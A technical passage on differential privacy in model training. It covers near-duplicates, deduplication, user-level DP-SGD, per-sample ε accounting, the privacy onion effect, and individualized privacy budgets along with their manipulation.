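Near-duplicates can also make an exposed sample look safe to an auditor who tests only the original. On image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues added eight slightly altered versions of each target image. For the most vulnerable images, the attack's advantage in detecting the original fell from 0.55 to 0.11, because the model had already learned the content from the altered versions and adding the original changed the model little. In a related experiment, as the number of versions grew from 1 to 16, the advantage in detecting the original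 fell from 0.09 to 0.01, while the advantage in detecting whether any version was present rose from 0.12 to 0.48.

In language models, by contrast, the exact text still left a trace beyond that of its variants. In a test on Wikipedia text, an attacker who knew that variants were present could detect the exact passage almost perfectly. In practice, an attacker rarely knows every variant. When Liu and colleagues' attacker allowed for only one of eight variants, its false positive rate was 70% instead of the intended 5%.

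### What deduplication can do

Removing duplicates before training reduces k without adding noise. If a string occurs seven times and the trainer keeps one copy, the guarantee for that string improves from ε = 14 to ε = 2. This works well for exact copies but less well for variants.

Liu and colleagues removed articles whose wording overlapped by 80% or more, measured as the share of five-token runs that two articles have in common, then trained again. With a nominal false positive rate of 5%, an attack based on the model's loss still labelled 99% of absent articles as members when the training data contained a variant with 70% to 80% overlap, and 92% when the overlap was 50% to 70%. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording raised the rate only to 10%. Lowering the 80% threshold would remove more variants, but also more articles that merely quote the same source.

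Deduplication doesn't remove a fact that occurs in unrelated texts, whatever similarity threshold it uses. For example, if 200 otherwise different emails end with the same phone number, the number is still there after deduplication.

Deduplication also uses the private data, so it can affect the guarantee. Removing exact copies doesn't weaken it, because adding one record to the original data adds at most one record to the cleaned data. Grouping similar records can weaken it. Suppose record X resembles both A and B, but A and B do not resemble each other. Without X, the trainer keeps A and B. With X, all three form one group, and if the trainer keeps only X, the two cleaned datasets differ in three records instead of one. A record that links many groups can change many more, and an ε computed for one record of the cleaned data then understates how much one original record can affect the model.

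### Facts about a person in other people's data

Even when the protected unit is a user, other users' records can reveal information about a person. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues give the example of a family whose members each discuss one relative's illness. If five users mention the illness, a user-level ε of 1 protects that fact only at ε = 5. Accounts also don't always match people. Someone with two accounts has an effective ε of 2 instead of 1, and several people may share one account.

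Ownership is even harder to assign for emails. If the trainer assigns each email only to its sender, the guarantee for Alice doesn't cover the emails that others sent to her, which may contain her secrets. The trainer can instead assign each email to its sender and all its recipients, then choose a subset of emails in which no user appears more than a fixed number of times. This covers more of what Alice wants to protect, but it discards data, especially from people who write to large groups.

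In some datasets, the records depend on each other so strongly that removing a few does not hide the information they contained. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical dataset about an infectious disease. If Alice infected her relatives and they infected others, the remaining records still give strong clues about her after hers is removed. Removing every trace of her infection might mean removing everyone, and a model that gave nearly the same results on the full dataset as on an empty one would be useless.

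Humphries and colleagues' objection about dependent records concerned an attacker who compares different populations. Here, Alice's own infection changed the other records, so she has a stronger case that the inference comes from her data, although ε does not limit it.

Other definitions address this directly. Under Pufferfish privacy, the data holder lists plausible probability distributions for the whole dataset, including how records depend on each other. An attacker who believes any of these distributions must learn very little about a person's secret from the release. However, several releases can each meet such a guarantee and together reveal a person's secret. Suppose three people each hold a secret bit, set by an independent fair coin flip. Publishing whether the sum of all three bits is odd reveals nothing about any one person's bit, and neither does publishing whether the sum of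 the first two is odd. Together, the two answers reveal the third person's bit.

DP-SGD makes thousands of releases, one per step, so it needs a guarantee that can be added up across steps, as ε can. Bai and colleagues prove that a Pufferfish guarantee has this property only if the procedure also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. They recommend starting from a differentially private procedure and choosing a smaller ε to allow for dependence between samples. The smaller ε requires more noise, and the resulting guarantee depends on how accurate the assumed distributions are.

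### Training with the user as the unit

The most direct way to protect everything a user contributed is to clip and sample users instead of records. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, call this user-wise DP-SGD. It changes only the start of each DP-SGD step:

1. Sample a batch of users.
2. For each sampled user, pick some of their records and average the gradients.
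3. Clip each user's average to length C.

When the protected unit is a user, the sum, the noise and the update stay the same. Removing a user changes the sum by at most C, whether that user wrote one email or 5,000. The privacy accounting also stays the same, except that q is now the probability of sampling a user. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* describes the federated learning version, in which a user's device can take several training steps and the trainer clips the total change in the parameters. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) applies the same approach to emails in its method for choosing public training data. It caps the number of emails per user in each step so that users with many emails don't dominate an update.

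Protecting each sender instead of each email requires more noise because there are fewer senders than emails. Chua, Huang and colleagues used about 240,000 emails from the Enron Corporation, with an average of 13 per sender and a median of 2. One sender had written 5,049. A batch of 1,000 is 0.4% of the emails but 5.5% of the senders. At large σ, the same μ for senders therefore requires about 13 times as much noise. The trainer could avoid this by collecting data from about 13 times as many senders.

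The alternative is to keep at most k records from each user, train with ordinary DP-SGD, and set the noise for a group of k. Chua, Huang and colleagues tried this on the Enron emails with Ganesh's accounting and a small language model, GPT-2, which had already learned from public text. The table shows the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, so lower is better:

| Emails kept per sender | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
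|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 32.0 | 35.7 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 34.3 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 35.2 |

Without privacy, using more emails per sender always helped. With privacy, more emails per sender also meant more noise, so five per sender gave the best result at ε = 1 and ε = 3. Even at ε = 8, the best private model was far worse than the model without privacy. The gap was much smaller on a set of book summaries with the book as the unit, where perplexity was about 27.0 at ε = 8 and 25.6 without privacy.

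Larger units make the shortage worse because a dataset contains fewer of them. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues estimate that private fine-tuning of a large language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. An online service may have that many users, but few if any datasets cover that many hospitals. They also note that one training run can have guarantees for several units, such as a small ε for each record and a larger one for each user. If the trainer publishes both, people who contributed one record and people who contributed hundreds can each see the limit that applies to them.

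## Does every sample get the same protection?

The same published ε applies to everyone who contributes one sample to a DP-SGD run, but the model may reveal much more about some of them than about others. The accountant computes ε as if every sample's clipped gradient had the maximum length C at every step. Many gradients are shorter, and the same noise hides a shorter gradient better.

### The shift of a short gradient

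When the target's clipped gradient has length C, the attacker's test on one step is the choice between N(0, σ²) and N(1, σ²) described earlier. Clipping leaves a shorter gradient, of length g, unchanged, so the choice is then between

N(0, σ²) and N(g/C, σ²)

The shift is g/(σC) instead of 1/σ, so the best attack on this step has

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + g/(σC))

With σ = 1, this gives:

| Gradient length | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 0.1% | Rényi loss, relative to a gradient of length C |
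|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9.2% | 1.8% | 1 |
| C/2 | 3.4% | 0.48% | 1/4 |
| C/10 | 1.3% | 0.14% | 1/100 |

The last column follows from a formula that *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) uses to track each sample separately. If the target is certainly in the batch and its gradient has length g, the step's Rényi divergence of order α is α · g²/(2σ²C²), so the privacy loss grows with the square of the gradient's length. In the example from Abadi and colleagues, a sample whose gradient had length C/2 at every step would have a shift of about 0.125 for the whole run instead of 0.25, and an ε of about 0.4 instead of 0.95.

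The formula does not contain the other samples' gradients, so resembling them helps a sample only indirectly. Training on similar samples usually lowers the loss on the target too, which shrinks its gradient. Resemblance would help directly if the trainer divided the sum of gradients by the actual number of samples in the batch. If four samples have the same gradient, adding a fifth with that gradient changes their sum but not their average. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, calculated this effect and found that larger batches then improved the protection of individual samples, the opposite of the usual pattern. But in the worst case one sample can move such an average by C, compared with C/L under a fixed divisor L, so a guarantee for every dataset would need far more noise.

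### Adding up one sample's losses

A sample's gradient lengths are unknown before training because they depend on the parameters, which depend on the noise. The usual composition rules require each step's privacy loss in advance. To use them for one sample, a privacy accountant would have to assume the longest clipped gradient the sample could have under any parameters, which for a neural network usually has length C, the clipping norm.

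Feldman and Zrnic solve this with a filter. They prove that a sample's Rényi losses can be summed as they occur, as long as the total can never exceed a budget set in advance. The filter drops each sample from training when its budget runs out. Every sample has the same formal guarantee, but those with short gradients can take part in more steps. Neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering, for the same reason as with the canary filter of Modi and colleagues.

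The extra steps helped little when the training settings were already good. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy rose from 93.3% to 93.6%, and at ε = 1 it did not rise. With a clipping norm 1.5 times the best value, accuracy at ε = 0.3 rose from 84.5% to 92.3%. Feldman and Zrnic explain that the hard samples already use up their budgets at the tuned clipping norm, so few useful samples have any budget left.

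In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) leave the training unchanged and calculate an ε for each sample afterwards. They treat the run's sequence of models as fixed, which determines the length of every gradient. They then add up each sample's privacy losses over that sequence. Measuring every gradient at every step would be too slow, so they measure the lengths a few times per epoch and round them to a hundredth of C. For 1,000 samples that they also tracked exactly, the estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the exact values.

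### How much ε varies between samples

The table shows the individual values that Yu and colleagues found at δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Training data | Lowest 10% of samples are below | Median | Average | Highest 10% are above | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

On MNIST, most samples had an ε less than a fifth of the worst case, and only about 3% reached the worst case. On CIFAR-10, about 35% reached it, so the published ε was accurate for a large minority of samples. Yu and colleagues suggest that the loss falls faster on easy tasks, which shrinks the gradients sooner.

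Samples that the model fits poorly get less protection. On every dataset, a sample's ε and the logarithm of its final loss had a correlation above 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the average ε for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44% higher than for cars, the class with the highest. When a model predicted gender from photographs of faces, the average ε for Asian faces, the group with the lowest accuracy, was 35% higher than for Indian faces, the group with the highest. Group size alone does not explain this gap, because both groups were small. The dataset had about 2,000 Asian faces and 2,800 Indian ones, compared with about 7,000 white ones. Giving more weight to the affected group, the usual remedy for low accuracy, would increase its influence on the model and therefore its privacy loss.

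On the private models, a simple loss attack had close to 50% accuracy for every group, so it could not confirm these differences. On models trained without privacy, its accuracy was 79.7% for cats and 61.4% for ships, the class with the lowest average ε. The results without privacy support the ranking of the classes but not the particular values of ε.

The spread also depends on the clipping norm C. In a smaller CIFAR-10 network, reducing C to a third of its initial value raised the average ε from 4.8 to 7.4 for cats but only from 4.2 to 5.5 for ships. With the smallest clipping norm, clipping shortened almost every gradient, so nearly 70% of samples reached the worst case, compared with about 2% with the largest.

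### Why a low individual ε is a weak promise

An individual ε of 1, as Yu and colleagues calculate it, does not show that an attacker can have at most 2.7 true positives per false positive on that sample. Their definition compares probabilities only among runs that passed through the same intermediate models they observed, while the TPR and FPR are shares of all possible runs. Thudi and colleagues object that such a guarantee would hold only if the intermediate models were not random.

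Thudi and colleagues therefore derive a bound that covers the randomness of training. It compares one particular dataset with the same dataset plus one sample. It replaces the largest possible loss at each step with an average over repeated training runs that gives extra weight to large losses. For some samples in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting ε was less than a tenth of the worst-case value. Correctly classified samples had lower ε than misclassified ones, and most of the improvement came in the second half of training. In the first few steps, the bound could be worse than the standard one.

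This result is strong evidence that, for many ordinary samples, no attack can succeed if the attacker has to work with typical training data. But estimating the average requires training several models, and the result holds only for the dataset tested. An attacker who can change the other records can change the gradients, and therefore the bound.

Individual values are also private, because a high value suggests that the model found a sample hard, for example because it had an unusual label. Under the accounting of Yu and colleagues, the trainer can safely tell each owner their own value, because it depends only on the owner's data and on models that already contain noise. This assumes that the privacy guarantee covers all the intermediate models, as it does with the usual accountants. If a value depends on the whole dataset, as in the bound of Thudi and colleagues, telling even the owner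 could reveal something about other people. The trainer can also publish statistics for the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues released the average and several quantiles with a further ε of only 0.1 and a typical error of about 1%.

### The privacy onion

A trainer might try to protect people by finding the most exposed samples and removing them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained 200,000 models without clipping or noise, each on a random half of the data, then ran LiRA on them and ranked the 50,000 images by how often the attack was right. They removed the 5,000 most exposed images, most of them unusual or mislabelled, and repeated the experiment.

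At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack found 1.5% of members in the full dataset, but 0.1% of members among the 45,000 images that would remain after the more unusual ones were removed. After the removal and retraining, it found 0.6% of the remaining members. Removing the unusual images exposed some images that had seemed safe.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The smaller dataset was not the cause, because the attack was about as successful as before when they removed 5,000 random images or the 5,000 least exposed. Chance in the ranking was not the cause either, because two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The effect also remained after they removed duplicates from the dataset. They compare it to what happens with a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training points closest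 to it. If someone removes those points and retrains the classifier, other points become the closest.

One person's withdrawal can therefore raise the risk for those who remain, and people whose data is most at risk may be the most likely to ask for its deletion. An audit that found a sample safe may be out of date after a few such requests. The worst-case ε of a DP-SGD run still applies after any number of deletions, because it holds for every dataset. Deletions can remove only the extra protection that some samples have beyond that guarantee.

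### Letting people choose their own ε

Some people may want more protection than others. Ordinary DP-SGD has to give everyone the smallest ε that anyone requests. *Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each group of samples its own guarantee, which limits the effect of adding a sample to that group or removing one. Only the trainer needs to know which ε each person chose. Anyone who publishes these choices should add noise, since a choice can be revealing. For example, a person with a rare disease may ask for a smaller ε.

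One version assigns each group its own clipping norm. Suppose half the samples need a noise multiplier of 1 and the other half need 2. The trainer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.33 and uses clipping norms of 1.33 for the first group and 0.67 for the second. The noise's standard deviation is then equal to the first group's clipping norm and twice the second group's, and the average clipping norm is 1.

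The other version keeps one clipping norm and one noise multiplier but gives each group its own sampling probability, so people who choose a small ε appear in fewer batches. In *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) report that this version gives more accurate models but makes one person's risk depend on what other people choose.

### How other people's choices affect the risk

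A person's sampling probability depends on the ε that others choose because the trainer keeps the expected batch size fixed. Suppose 1,000 people contribute one sample each and the expected batch size is 100. If everyone chooses the same ε, each sample has a sampling probability of 10%. If 800 people choose a smaller ε and get a probability of 5%, they fill 40 places on average, so the other 200 need a probability of 30% to fill the remaining 60. The trainer also adds more noise so that these 200 people still get the ε they chose.

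DP-SGD runs with the same (ε, δ) can have different trade-off curves, depending on their sampling rate and noise. When sampling is rare and noise is low, much of the leakage occurs in a few outcomes with very large privacy losses. A tiny δ depends on exactly these outcomes, so the trainer has to keep leakage in ordinary outcomes low to meet the target. With frequent sampling and more noise, the losses are more even, and the same (ε, δ) allows more leakage overall.

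Kaiser and colleagues calculated this effect for 50,000 samples, batches of 128 and five epochs. For people with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻¹², the largest possible advantage ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on how many others had a different ε and how large that other ε was. The risk rose when more people chose a smaller ε. A Gaussian trade-off curve with the same ε and δ has an advantage of about 0.42, close to the top of this range. The effect should therefore be weaker in runs whose curves are already nearly Gaussian, such as long runs with a lot of noise.

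An attacker can cause this increase deliberately. Kaiser and colleagues describe a dishonest trainer who has agreed to a maximum ε for each person. Without breaking any agreement, the trainer can use the maximum for the target and much smaller values for everyone else. Contributors can attempt the same thing by agreeing among themselves to choose a very small ε. If five hospitals supply equal amounts of data and four of them collude, those four choose ε for 80% of the data. Neither attack reveals anything by itself, but both make a later membership inference attack easier.

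Kaiser and colleagues ran the experiment on records of credit card customers. They kept the targets' ε at 32 and lowered everyone else's from 32 to 4. They tested 1,000 targets at four settings, with 64 models for each combination of target and setting, or 256,000 in total. Their exposure score was the distance between the two bell curves in LiRA divided by the sum of their widths. The attack raised this score for 62% of the targets, by up to 0.5.

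The 62% is the share of people whose exposure increased, not the share whom an attacker could identify. With only 64 models, chance can move the score by about 0.1, so large increases are better evidence than small ones. The experiment also let the attacker control every other person's ε, and Kaiser and colleagues only infer that a smaller group of colluding contributors would have a proportionally smaller effect. They chose δ = 10⁻¹² partly because it makes the effect easier to see. In a comparison of two settings with similar overall protection, the largest advantage varied by 0.16 at that δ and by 0.07 at δ = 10⁻³.

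A separate experiment, which randomly assigned people one of two values of ε, provides broader evidence. In nine of ten combinations of dataset and settings, exposure rose significantly as more people had the smaller ε. When the trainer used individual clipping norms instead, the trend was about a tenth as strong. This fits the theory, because a person's trade-off curve then depends only on the ratio of the noise to their own clipping norm, and other people's choices do not affect that ratio.

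Even without a fixed batch size, one person's choice of ε can change everyone's trade-off curve, because everyone still shares one noise multiplier. This can happen when the trainer sets that multiplier from the smallest or largest ε in the dataset.

Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number, Δ̄, to each person's guarantee. It limits how far that person's trade-off curve can move from the curve they would have if everyone chose the same ε. If a run would exceed the limit, the trainer can switch to individual clipping norms or add public data with an ε chosen to bring the run back within the limit.

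The value of this promise depends on how small Δ̄ is. Kaiser and colleagues use 0.05 in their illustration, which keeps the overall advantage close to what a person would expect. But it lets the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rise to five percentage points above the original curve's TPR at an FPR of 5.1%, a total of more than 10%. A person worried about confident identification would need a much smaller Δ̄, or a guarantee that specifies the whole curve. Kaiser and colleagues consider specifying the whole curve but think contributors would find it harder to understand than ε and δ.
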